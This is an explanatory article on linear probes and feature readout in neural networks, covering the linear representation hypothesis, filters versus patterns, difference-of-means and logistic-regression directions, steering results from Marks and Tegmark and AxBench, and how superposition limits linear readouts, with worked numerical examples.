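# Linear probes and feature readout in neural networks: what can be read, how well, and what the network uses

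## Activations, features and linear probes

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activity. For example, a probe might predict whether the text a language model is processing is in French, grammatical or true. The probe multiplies each number in one layer's activity by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples without changing the network.

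Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A probe's success shows that someone with labelled examples could read the property from that layer, but not that the network's own later layers do. Much of the research on probes is about this difference between what can be read and what the network uses.

### Layers, activation vectors and the residual stream

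A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and outputs a new list. The activation vector, written h, is the list that a layer produces for one input at one position. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a separate vector for the token at each position. The number of entries in h is its dimension, d.

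Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running vector per token. That vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer takes a linear function of the running vector as its input and adds its output back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, and information passes between layers only through it. It has from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

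The stream also has no natural axes. If the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match, the network would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason for the 417th number in the vector to stand for anything, and the search for meaning has to look at directions, which combine many numbers.

The tool for reading a direction is the inner product. Take a second list of d numbers, the readout vector b, multiply matching entries and add:

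⟨b, h⟩ = b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + … (over all d entries)

If h = (2, −1, 3) and b = (1, 0, 0.5), their inner product is 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5. The inner product equals how far h extends along the direction of b, multiplied by the length of b. It is zero when the two vectors are at right angles.

A neuron, a single unit of the next layer, also starts by computing an inner product with the vector it receives. If one weighted sum recovers a property, a single downstream neuron could therefore recover it in one step, whereas a property stored in nonlinear form would take several layers to retrieve. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give this as one reason to expect networks to store information in linear form.

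### What counts as a feature

A feature is a property that has a value for each input. The value might be 1 if the text is in French and 0 if not, or a number for how favourable a film review is. The term is hard to define precisely, and Elhage and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. Under the first, any function of the input is a feature, so "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat" does. Under the second, a feature is any property that people understand, which would exclude a chemical pattern that nobody has named yet, even if a network that predicts the shapes of proteins depends on it. Under the third, a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

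Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature broadly as a function from texts to numbers, which exists whether or not any network represents it. Probing needs this broad definition because the researcher picks a property before looking for it in a network.

A linear probe may fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong feature to look for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer that other researchers had trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear probes on this network reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when predicting whether a disc was black or white, but 99% when predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

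### How researchers train a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for networks that classify images. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the class of the image. The probes did not affect the network's own training. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last, and it fell at almost every step.

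Some of that fall may be because the later probes had more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each layer's activity into one number per channel, and the number of channels grows from 3 in the image to 2,048 in the last block. But the error also fell, from 0.77 to 0.51, across the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

The result arises because a linear probe measures the format of information, and later layers put the information into a more convenient format. No layer can hold more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, and the raw pixels already contain everything needed to recognise a lion. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone decide whether to run.

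The procedure has changed little since. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a complete recent example. It investigates whether language models carry a signal for grammaticality that is distinct from a sentence's probability.

1. Collect labelled inputs. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a damaged copy of each where they could, by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five, or shuffling a run of five. The originals counted as grammatical and the copies as ungrammatical.
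2. Choose a position and a layer, and record the activations. They used the last token, generally a punctuation mark. In these models a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so the last vector alone can reflect the whole sentence. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and yields 4,096 numbers per sentence at each of them.
3. Fit a logistic regression. The probe computes a score s = ⟨b, h⟩ + c, where c is a constant that sets the threshold, and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that the sentence is grammatical. Fitting adjusts b and c to make the correct labels as probable as possible, minus a penalty on the squared length of b. The penalty discourages large weights that merely fit accidents of the training examples.
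4. Test on held-out data. They fitted the probes on 80% of the sentences and used the other 20% to choose the strength of the penalty and the best layer, which was layer 11 for Llama-3.1-8B. A score on the data that picked the winner tends to come out too high, so for the real test they turned to collections of sentences that other researchers had built for judging grammaticality.

Each step involves choices, and several recent papers tune them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), for example, compares logistic regression with simpler ways of finding b, including the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. It also compares the last token with an average over all tokens, and for Llama-3.3-70B it settles on logistic regression over averaged tokens at layer 33.

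The split between training and test data also needs care. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) uses probes to detect which motive a text states, and several texts may describe the same event. It puts all texts about one event on the same side of the split, because a probe could otherwise score well by detecting the event instead of the motive.

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. R-squared suits features with numerical values. It is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance, so 1 is a perfect readout and 0 is no better than guessing the average every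 time.

How good a probe looks can depend heavily on the measure. In CoLA, one of Wang and colleagues' test collections, 70.4% of the sentences are acceptable, so a probe that labels every sentence acceptable would have an accuracy of 70% but an AUROC of 0.5. Their probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of about 0.81 on CoLA, compared with about 0.69 for the probability the model assigns to the sentence. On BLiMP, a collection of matched pairs in which one sentence contains an error, the same probe had an AUROC of only 0.76, yet it scored the grammatical sentence above its partner in about 84% of pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical except for the error, while AUROC also compares sentences from different pairs, which can differ in length, vocabulary and construction.

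The probes did worse than sentence probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which is some evidence that they pick up grammar rather than oddity in general.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for why such simple readouts work is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. An early sign came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen". Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and they complain that much of this work leaves the claim too loose to test. The claim that all features are directions is false, since language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and the weaker claim that some features are directions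 is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs at a time. This seems right, and it matches what a single probe can test.

Even for one layer there are two claims to separate, as Garg and colleagues point out. Linear representation is a claim about how the activation vector comes about. Each of m features has a feature vector a, and the activation vector is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the value z of its feature on the current input:

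h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Linear accessibility is a claim about getting the values back out. It requires that for each feature i there is a readout vector bᵢ whose inner product with h stays within a small error ε of the true value, on every input in some permitted set:

|⟨bᵢ, h⟩ − zᵢ| < ε

Linear representation does not guarantee linear readout. For example, a layer might have a single number, to which "the text is French" adds 1 and "the text is a question" adds −1. Both features are represented linearly, but a French question and an English statement both give 0, so no weight on that number can return the right value of "French" for both. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but networks may well represent more features than that, a condition called superposition. If so, the feature vectors must overlap, and the readout for one feature picks up some of the signal from others.

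Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are built on a version of both claims and are trained without labels. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a given direction and try to name the feature.

### Readability, readout quality and use

A feature is readable at a layer if some readout of a specified kind (linear by default) recovers it better than a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label. Readout quality is how accurately a particular reader, such as a researcher's probe or the network's next layer, recovers the feature's value. The network uses a feature if its later computation depends on that feature.

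Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) use the first distinction in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* to explain why networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. Suppose a layer of an image network represents "yellow" along some direction, and further training rotates that direction but leaves the next layer's readout vector unchanged. "Yellow" may be as readable as before, but the next layer now reads it badly, and refitting the readout would repair the damage. If training had instead shrunk the feature vector until other features obscured it, "yellow" would be less readable, and no change to later layers could fully restore it.

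Showing that a network uses a state requires different evidence from showing that a probe can read it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines a classifier as using a state if intervening to change the state's value changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. The paper also proves that a successful readout does not imply use. For example, a probe can read a direction to which the next layer gives zero weight.

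Probes can read a feature from a trained model even when the model's answers don't reflect it. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), probes on five language models distinguished insecure code from secure code with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.77. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, the same models scored 0.49 to 0.52, which is about chance. The probes read the feature fairly well, but these figures don't show whether the models use it. The later layers may ignore the signal, or they may respond to it in some way that a yes-or-no question fails to bring out.

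For example, suppose every parcel at a depot has a handwritten postcode. A clerk can read 99 in 100 correctly, but the depot's sorting camera gets only 60 in 100 right. On Sundays all parcels leave in one van, so changing a postcode wouldn't change which van its parcel leaves in. The depot doesn't use the postcodes that day, even though they are readable. On Mondays there are ten vans, and the depot uses the camera's readings to assign parcels to them. It now uses the postcodes, though the camera is no more accurate than on Sunday.

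## The direction that reads a feature and the direction that writes it

If a network adds a feature vector a to its activations whenever the text is French, the best readout vector b for detecting French has the same direction as a only if nothing else varies along a. When other features do, the best b tilts away from a to cancel them. This tilt makes b worse than a for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what the network does.

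### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. One feature, t, is 1 if the text is French and 0 if not, and half the texts are French. Another feature, s, is how formal the text is. It follows a standard normal distribution (average 0, variance 1) whatever the language. The activation vector is

h = t(1, 0) + s(1, 1) + noise

and the noise has a variance of 0.01 in each coordinate. The feature vector for French is therefore (1, 0).

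Reading along (1, 0) gives the first coordinate, which equals t + s + noise. French raises it by 1, but formality also shifts it, with a standard deviation of about 1. The best threshold, 0.5, gives an accuracy of about 69%.

Reading along (1, −1) subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Formality adds the same amount to both, so it cancels, leaving t plus the difference of two small noise terms. That difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and accuracy rises to about 99.98%. The second coordinate carries no information about French on its own, but subtracting it helps because it measures formality.

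The ranking reverses for steering. Adding (1, 0) raises t by one and leaves s unchanged. Adding (1, −1), which equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), raises t by two and lowers s by one. Halving the vector would correct the overshoot in t, but it would still make the text less formal.

### Two ways to estimate a direction

Nobody knows the feature vectors of a real network in advance, so researchers estimate directions from labelled examples. The simplest estimate is the difference of means, Δ = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the positive and negative examples. Suppose that linear representation holds, so that h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, and that the feature of interest is either 0 or 1. Averaging within each class and subtracting then gives

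Δ = a + Σⱼ (average zⱼ among positives − average zⱼ among negatives) aⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features. If each of them has the same average in both classes, the sum vanishes and Δ = a. In the example, formality averages zero in both French and non-French texts, so Δ is (1, 0).

The second estimate aims for accurate reading. Let S be the within-class covariance matrix, a d-by-d table of how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same class and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Along a readout vector b, the gap between the class averages is ⟨b, Δ⟩ and the variance within each class is bᵀSb. A good readout makes the gap large compared with the spread, so the quantity to maximise is

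⟨b, Δ⟩² / bᵀSb

and the solution, up to scale, is b = S⁻¹Δ. One way to see this is to change coordinates so that the variation within each class is equal in every direction, a step called whitening. The spread no longer depends on the choice of direction, so the best readout in the new coordinates is the difference of means. Converting back to the old coordinates introduces the inverse covariance matrix.

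This method is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. In the example, it gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.99). The direction is not exactly (1, −1) because the method also accounts for the noise.

Logistic regression finds nearly the same direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that the two agree exactly if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix and the data are unlimited. With limited data they can differ, because an activation vector of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, too many to estimate accurately from a few thousand examples. The penalty on large weights then affects which direction logistic regression finds. With balanced classes, a very strong penalty pulls that direction towards Δ.

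Correcting for covariance can make a probe much more accurate on real activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which of two conflicting instructions the model will follow. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected difference of means. A classifier that used only surface properties of the prompts reached about 0.80, almost the same as the uncorrected difference of means. Each method was scored at a different layer, though, so the choice of direction may not explain all of the differences between the probes.

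### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers encountered this problem earlier. An electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain, and a linear classifier might use one electrode only to subtract interference from another electrode's signal. A map of the classifier's weights across the head would then highlight a place where the signal of interest does not appear.

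Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, separated two kinds of model. A backward model recovers a signal from the measurements, and its weights are a filter. A forward model describes how the signal shows up in the measurements, and its weights are a pattern. In the terms used here, a filter is a readout vector and a pattern is an estimate of a feature vector. They also gave a formula that turns a filter into a pattern. For a single readout it is

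pattern = Cov(h) b / Var(⟨b, h⟩)

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes together. The result is the slope of each coordinate against the readout's score, or how much that coordinate changes on average when the score rises by one. When a decoder has several outputs, the inverse covariance matrix of their scores replaces the division, as in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, which uses the formula to find which areas of the cortex contribute to a speech decoder.

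In the two-dimensional example, Cov(h) has rows (1.26, 1) and (1, 1.01). Multiplying it by the filter (1, −0.99) gives (0.27, 0.0001), and dividing by the variance of the score, 0.27, gives roughly (1, 0). This is the feature vector, even though the filter points about 45 degrees away from it.

A pattern describes a relationship but may not predict well. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, a guide to such methods, recommends using the converted model only for interpretation, because it isn't guaranteed to predict new brain responses well.

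*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to neural networks and shows that, for a feature with two equally common values, the pattern is the difference of means up to scale. Researchers with labelled data can therefore find it by subtracting one class mean from the other, without training a probe. Another way to get nearly the same direction is to shuffle each coordinate separately within each class, then fit a logistic regression. Shuffling keeps the class means but destroys the correlations between coordinates that the regression would otherwise use. If all the coordinates vary by similar amounts, the fitted direction is close to Δ.

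In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) checked how much filters and patterns differ in practice. They took activation vectors from a language model's written-out reasoning and copied each one into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. They then trained 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, to predict which vectors would lead to a correct answer.

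The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99. Between the pattern and the probe's own weights, it was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The weights also depended more on the training questions than the patterns did. Among five versions of each probe, trained on different subsets of the questions, the least similar pair of weights had a median cosine of 0.82 for one model and 0.84 for the other, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

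Fel and colleagues also place the two directions on a single scale. For a direction of length 1, let R² be its squared correlation with the label and V the variance of the activations along it. The direction that maximises R² × V^γ is the filter when γ is 0 and the difference of means when γ is 1. When γ is very large, it is the direction in which the activations vary most, whatever the label. In the French example, R² is 0.93 along (1, −1) and only 0.20 along (1, 0), but the activations vary so little along (1, −1) that R² × V is 0.125 there and 0.25 along (1, 0).

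They tested this range on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, using training data in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird. They trained classifiers on a vision model's activations with a penalty for responding to changes along an estimated background direction, then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. This was only 61 to 63% when they used the filter as the direction, but over 94% when they used the difference of means, and values of γ between 1 and 2 all worked about equally well. With the penalty along the filter, the classifier could still use the background through the directions in which the activations varied more.

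### Which vectors have to be at right angles

People often say that a network can keep features apart by giving them orthogonal directions, meaning directions at right angles. Garg and colleagues show that linear readout needs something else. In their example, a layer represents two features, "cat" and "happy", with feature vectors that are not orthogonal. The readout for "cat" is

⟨b_cat, h⟩ = z_cat⟨b_cat, a_cat⟩ + z_happy⟨b_cat, a_happy⟩

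This equals z_cat exactly if the first inner product is 1 and the second is 0. So b_cat has to be orthogonal to a_happy, and b_happy to a_cat, but a_cat and a_happy don't have to be orthogonal to each other. The French example works the same way, since (1, −1) is orthogonal to formality's vector (1, 1).

Cancelling another feature completely requires a longer readout vector, which amplifies noise. If a_cat has length 1 and lies at an angle θ to a_happy, then in two dimensions b_cat must have length 1/sin θ. At 45 degrees the effect is small. But if formality's vector had length 1 and lay only 5 degrees from the vector for French, with the same noise as before, complete cancellation would give an accuracy of about 67%, slightly worse than the 69% from ignoring formality. Linear discriminant analysis finds the best compromise, which reaches about 75%.

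Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's readout vector can be almost orthogonal to its feature vector, even while the feature vectors of different features nearly coincide. Their construction uses nearly orthogonal unit vectors, with one vector cᵢ for each feature and two extra vectors, p and q. Feature i has the feature vector cᵢ + λp and the readout vector cᵢ + λq. Because p and q are nearly orthogonal, the large shared terms λp and λq barely affect any readout. With λ = 3, the cosine is about 0.1 between a feature's own two vectors and about 0.9 between the feature vectors of two different features.

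This arrangement depends on long vectors. If neither vector is longer than γ and every readout is accurate to within ε, the cosine between a feature's two vectors must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². So if both vectors have length 1 and ε is small, they must point in nearly the same direction.

Sparse autoencoders have separate weights for reading and writing a feature. The encoder computes how active each dictionary feature is, and the decoder adds the feature's direction to the reconstruction. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion over which weights are the "true" feature vector. Fel and colleagues treat the encoder as a filter and the decoder as a pattern, and note that the two coincide only if the dictionary's directions are all orthogonal. They recommend using the encoder to detect a feature and the decoder to change it.

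*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) connects reading and writing at the model's output. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of its final activation vector with an output vector for that word, so the difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" is a readout vector for a concept, roughly "female rather than male". Park and colleagues looked for a vector that, when added to the activations, would change this concept without changing others, such as the language of the word. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, and define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal.

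The inner product is estimated as xᵀC⁻¹y, where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the whole vocabulary. If u is a concept's readout vector, C⁻¹u is the vector to add. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns a reading direction into a writing direction. Multiplying by S⁻¹ in linear discriminant analysis does the opposite, because S describes the spread of activations, while C describes the spread of readout vectors. The estimate assumes that separable concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary, which may not hold for a given pair of concepts.

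### Steering a model with truth directions

Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of direction on statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", using the LLaMA-2 language models. Their mass-mean probe uses the difference of means as its direction. It also applies the covariance correction, but only when the test data come from the same collection as the training data, because the covariance may differ in other data.

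The methods read the feature about equally well on the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. On the smallest, with 7 billion, mass-mean probes did worse than logistic regression. Probes trained on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts scored over 95% on statements about Spanish vocabulary in the larger models, whichever method was used.

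The steering results varied much more. The model received two labelled examples and then a statement about a Spanish word, and had to continue with TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it for true ones. An effect of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse for true statements.

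| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
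| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The evidence that the difference of means steers better is strong for the 13B model, where it won all eight comparisons, mostly by a wide margin. The evidence is modest for the 70B model, where it won six of eight and several of the differences are small.

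Part of the gap may come from how far each vector moved the activations. Marks and Tegmark scaled every direction so that adding it moved the probe's score from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. If the cosine between a probe's direction and Δ is c, the scaled vector covers only c² of the distance along Δ. In the French example that is half the distance. At a cosine of 0.3, as in Mehrafarin and Konstas's Llama probes, it would be 9%. A probe's score can therefore change fully from false to true while later layers that read a different direction receive only a small change.

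### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the largest direct comparison of methods for detecting and steering concepts. They used 500 concepts at each of four sites: two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training examples. For detection, the tests included difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, another language model rated the outputs from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. These are the averages over the four sites:

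| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high on steering. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns. The difference of means won 59% of steering comparisons against the SAE feature chosen by its description, and the probe won 43% against the same feature.

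Cancelling interference should improve a readout, but 144 examples are too few to estimate covariances among thousands of dimensions well, which may explain the tie on detection. The task also left little room for improvement, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

The difference of means was still a weak steering method. Asking the model to include the concept worked far better, as did fine-tuning, which scored between 0.615 and 0.741. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to read the concept (detect it) and to write it (make the desired responses more probable). Its steering score was more than double that of the difference of means, with almost no loss in detection.

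Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because their features were poorly described. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users give posts on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, and kept the best 50 matches for each site. They steered with decoder directions, following Haufe and colleagues' argument. For several sites, the scores came close to those of LoRA, a fine-tuning method in AxBench, but stayed below those of prompting. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on the different ones in AxBench, so some of the improvement may come from easier concepts.

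AxBench also chooses the best steering strength separately for each concept. A later benchmark, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), keeps one fixed setting and tests whether steering still works under stress and whether the model retains its other abilities. This setup is closer to how developers would have to use a steering vector in a product.

Steering with the average difference may have no effect, even if the average is estimated reliably, when the useful direction varies from one input to the next. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from activation vectors that had led to right and wrong answers. They rotated Llama 3.1 8B's last activation vector towards that direction before the model began to answer, which raised its accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task and used that average for every question, accuracy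 stayed at 46%. Building the directions required the correct answers, so the 85% doesn't measure what the model could do unaided.

### When features are correlated

The main objection to the difference of means is that it equals the feature vector only if the other features have the same average in both classes. Suppose French texts in the sample are more formal, with s averaging 0.5 for French and 0 for the rest. Then Δ is (1, 0) + 0.5(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), and steering along it makes the text more formal as well as more French. Haufe and colleagues' formula has the same problem because it converts the best filter into Δ.

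The covariance-corrected readout changes much less, from (1, −0.99) to about (1, −0.98), because formality still varies a lot within each class and the readout still has to cancel that variation. The correlation therefore distorts the writing direction more than the reading direction. But if formality were always exactly 1 for French texts and 0 for others, no method could determine from these examples which part of Δ belonged to which feature.

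Correlations of this kind are easy to create by accident. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and the Gemma model under test wrote the negative ones, so the difference of means for a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge may include a general difference between the two models' writing. Marks and Tegmark found a related problem when they trained a probe to distinguish probable from improbable text, with no labels for truth. The probe was worse than chance at detecting truth on some collections, yet adding its difference of means had an effect of 0.70 on the 13B model in the false-to-true test. They suggest this happened because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish vocabulary statements. Successful steering on those statements therefore can't show that a direction represents truth rather than probability.

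The usual remedy is to choose examples in which the correlation disappears. Fel and colleagues recommend balanced contrastive data, in which the feature of interest varies independently of the others, even if they always occur together in the network's training data. For Waterbirds, this would mean showing each type of bird against each background.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their negations. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so a probe trained only on statements like "Paris is in France" might learn association instead of truth. "Paris is not in France" contains the same association but is false, so the probe can't separate the two statements by association alone. Adding negations raised the false-to-true effect of the difference of means from 0.77 to 0.85 on the 13B model and from 0.58 to 0.81 on the 70B model.

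Adding opposite statements to the training data didn't always help. When "smaller than" statements were added to the "larger than" ones, probes became more accurate on the Spanish vocabulary statements, but on the 13B model the false-to-true effect of the difference of means fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this. A more basic limit is that researchers can balance only the features they have thought of.

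## How overlapping features limit a linear readout

In the French example, a readout vector could cancel formality because the layer had a spare direction. In general, a readout vector with d entries can be at right angles to at most d − 1 independent feature vectors. Under superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, so some features must disturb the readout of others. How much harm this does depends on how many features are active at once, how they are correlated, and whether the readout must recover a feature's exact value or only detect its presence.

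### Superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn superposition when features are rare. They generated lists of m feature values, each of which was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A toy model compressed each list into d numbers, h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, and then tried to reconstruct the list. It estimated feature i as

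ReLU(⟨aᵢ, h⟩ + cᵢ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and cᵢ is a constant that the model learns. The model therefore reads each feature with the same vector that writes it.

Without the ReLU, the model represented only the d most important features, each in its own dimension, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were always active. As Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer, the model represented more of them, and their vectors overlapped. The vectors first formed opposite pairs, in which one is the negative of the other, and later triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

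Overlap causes little error when features are rare, because most inputs with any active feature have only one. That feature's overlap with the others produces false readings for inactive features, but the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a negative bias cᵢ removes small positive ones too. Overlap still causes errors when several features are active together, which happens less often as features become rarer.

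Elhage and colleagues also calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied:

|aᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩²

where the sum includes feature i itself. The fraction is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others, 1/2 for a member of an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. In models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at fractions like these. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and the evidence, note that the fractions can never add up to more than d. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such tidy shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model, and they thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

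### Signal, interference and residual

Any linear readout has three parts. If r is the part of the activation vector that the listed features don't account for, the readout of feature i is

⟨bᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ + ⟨bᵢ, r⟩

where the sum runs over all features except i.

- **Signal**, zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩, is the contribution of the feature itself. It equals the feature's value if the inner product is 1, and multiplying the readout vector by a constant can always make it so.
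- **Interference** is the sum over the other features. Inactive features contribute nothing to it. Active ones contribute in proportion to the overlap between their feature vectors and the readout vector, and their contributions can be positive or negative, so they may partly cancel.
- **Residual noise**, ⟨bᵢ, r⟩, comes from everything else, such as random variation or structure that doesn't fit the linear model.

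Researchers can calculate each part of a linear readout in a toy model, but nobody has a complete list of features for a trained language model, so interference from an unlisted feature looks the same as residual noise.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents three features, whose vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

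The inner product of any two is −1/2. If each feature is either 0 or 1, reading it with its own feature vector gives these results:

| Active features | Linear readouts of 1, 2 and 3 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the linear readout wrongly assigns −1/2 to each of the other two. The ReLU sets both errors to zero and leaves the correct value unchanged, so recovery is exact. The same is true for any positive value of the active feature.

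With two active features, the ReLU returns half the correct value for each. A threshold of 1/4 still correctly identifies which of the three features are present. With all three active, the vectors add up to zero, so the layer's activations are the same as when none are active, and no readout, however complex, can distinguish the two cases.

### Two features on a line

The difference between linear and nonlinear readouts is easy to calculate in the earlier example, where a layer has a single number to which "French" adds 1 and "question" adds −1. If each feature is present in a fraction p of texts, independently of the other, the two contribute equally to the number's variance. Any linear readout of French therefore varies as much with questions as with French, and the best one has an R-squared of 1/2. Making both features rarer doesn't help, because their variances shrink by the same factor.

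A ReLU readout estimates French as ReLU(h) and "question" as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are right unless the text is a French question, which happens with probability p². For each feature,

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The ReLU readout's R-squared is 0.89 if each feature is present in 10% of texts and 0.99 if each is present in 1%. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer, while the linear readout's R-squared stays at 1/2. A low linear R-squared therefore does not show that a feature is absent from the layer.

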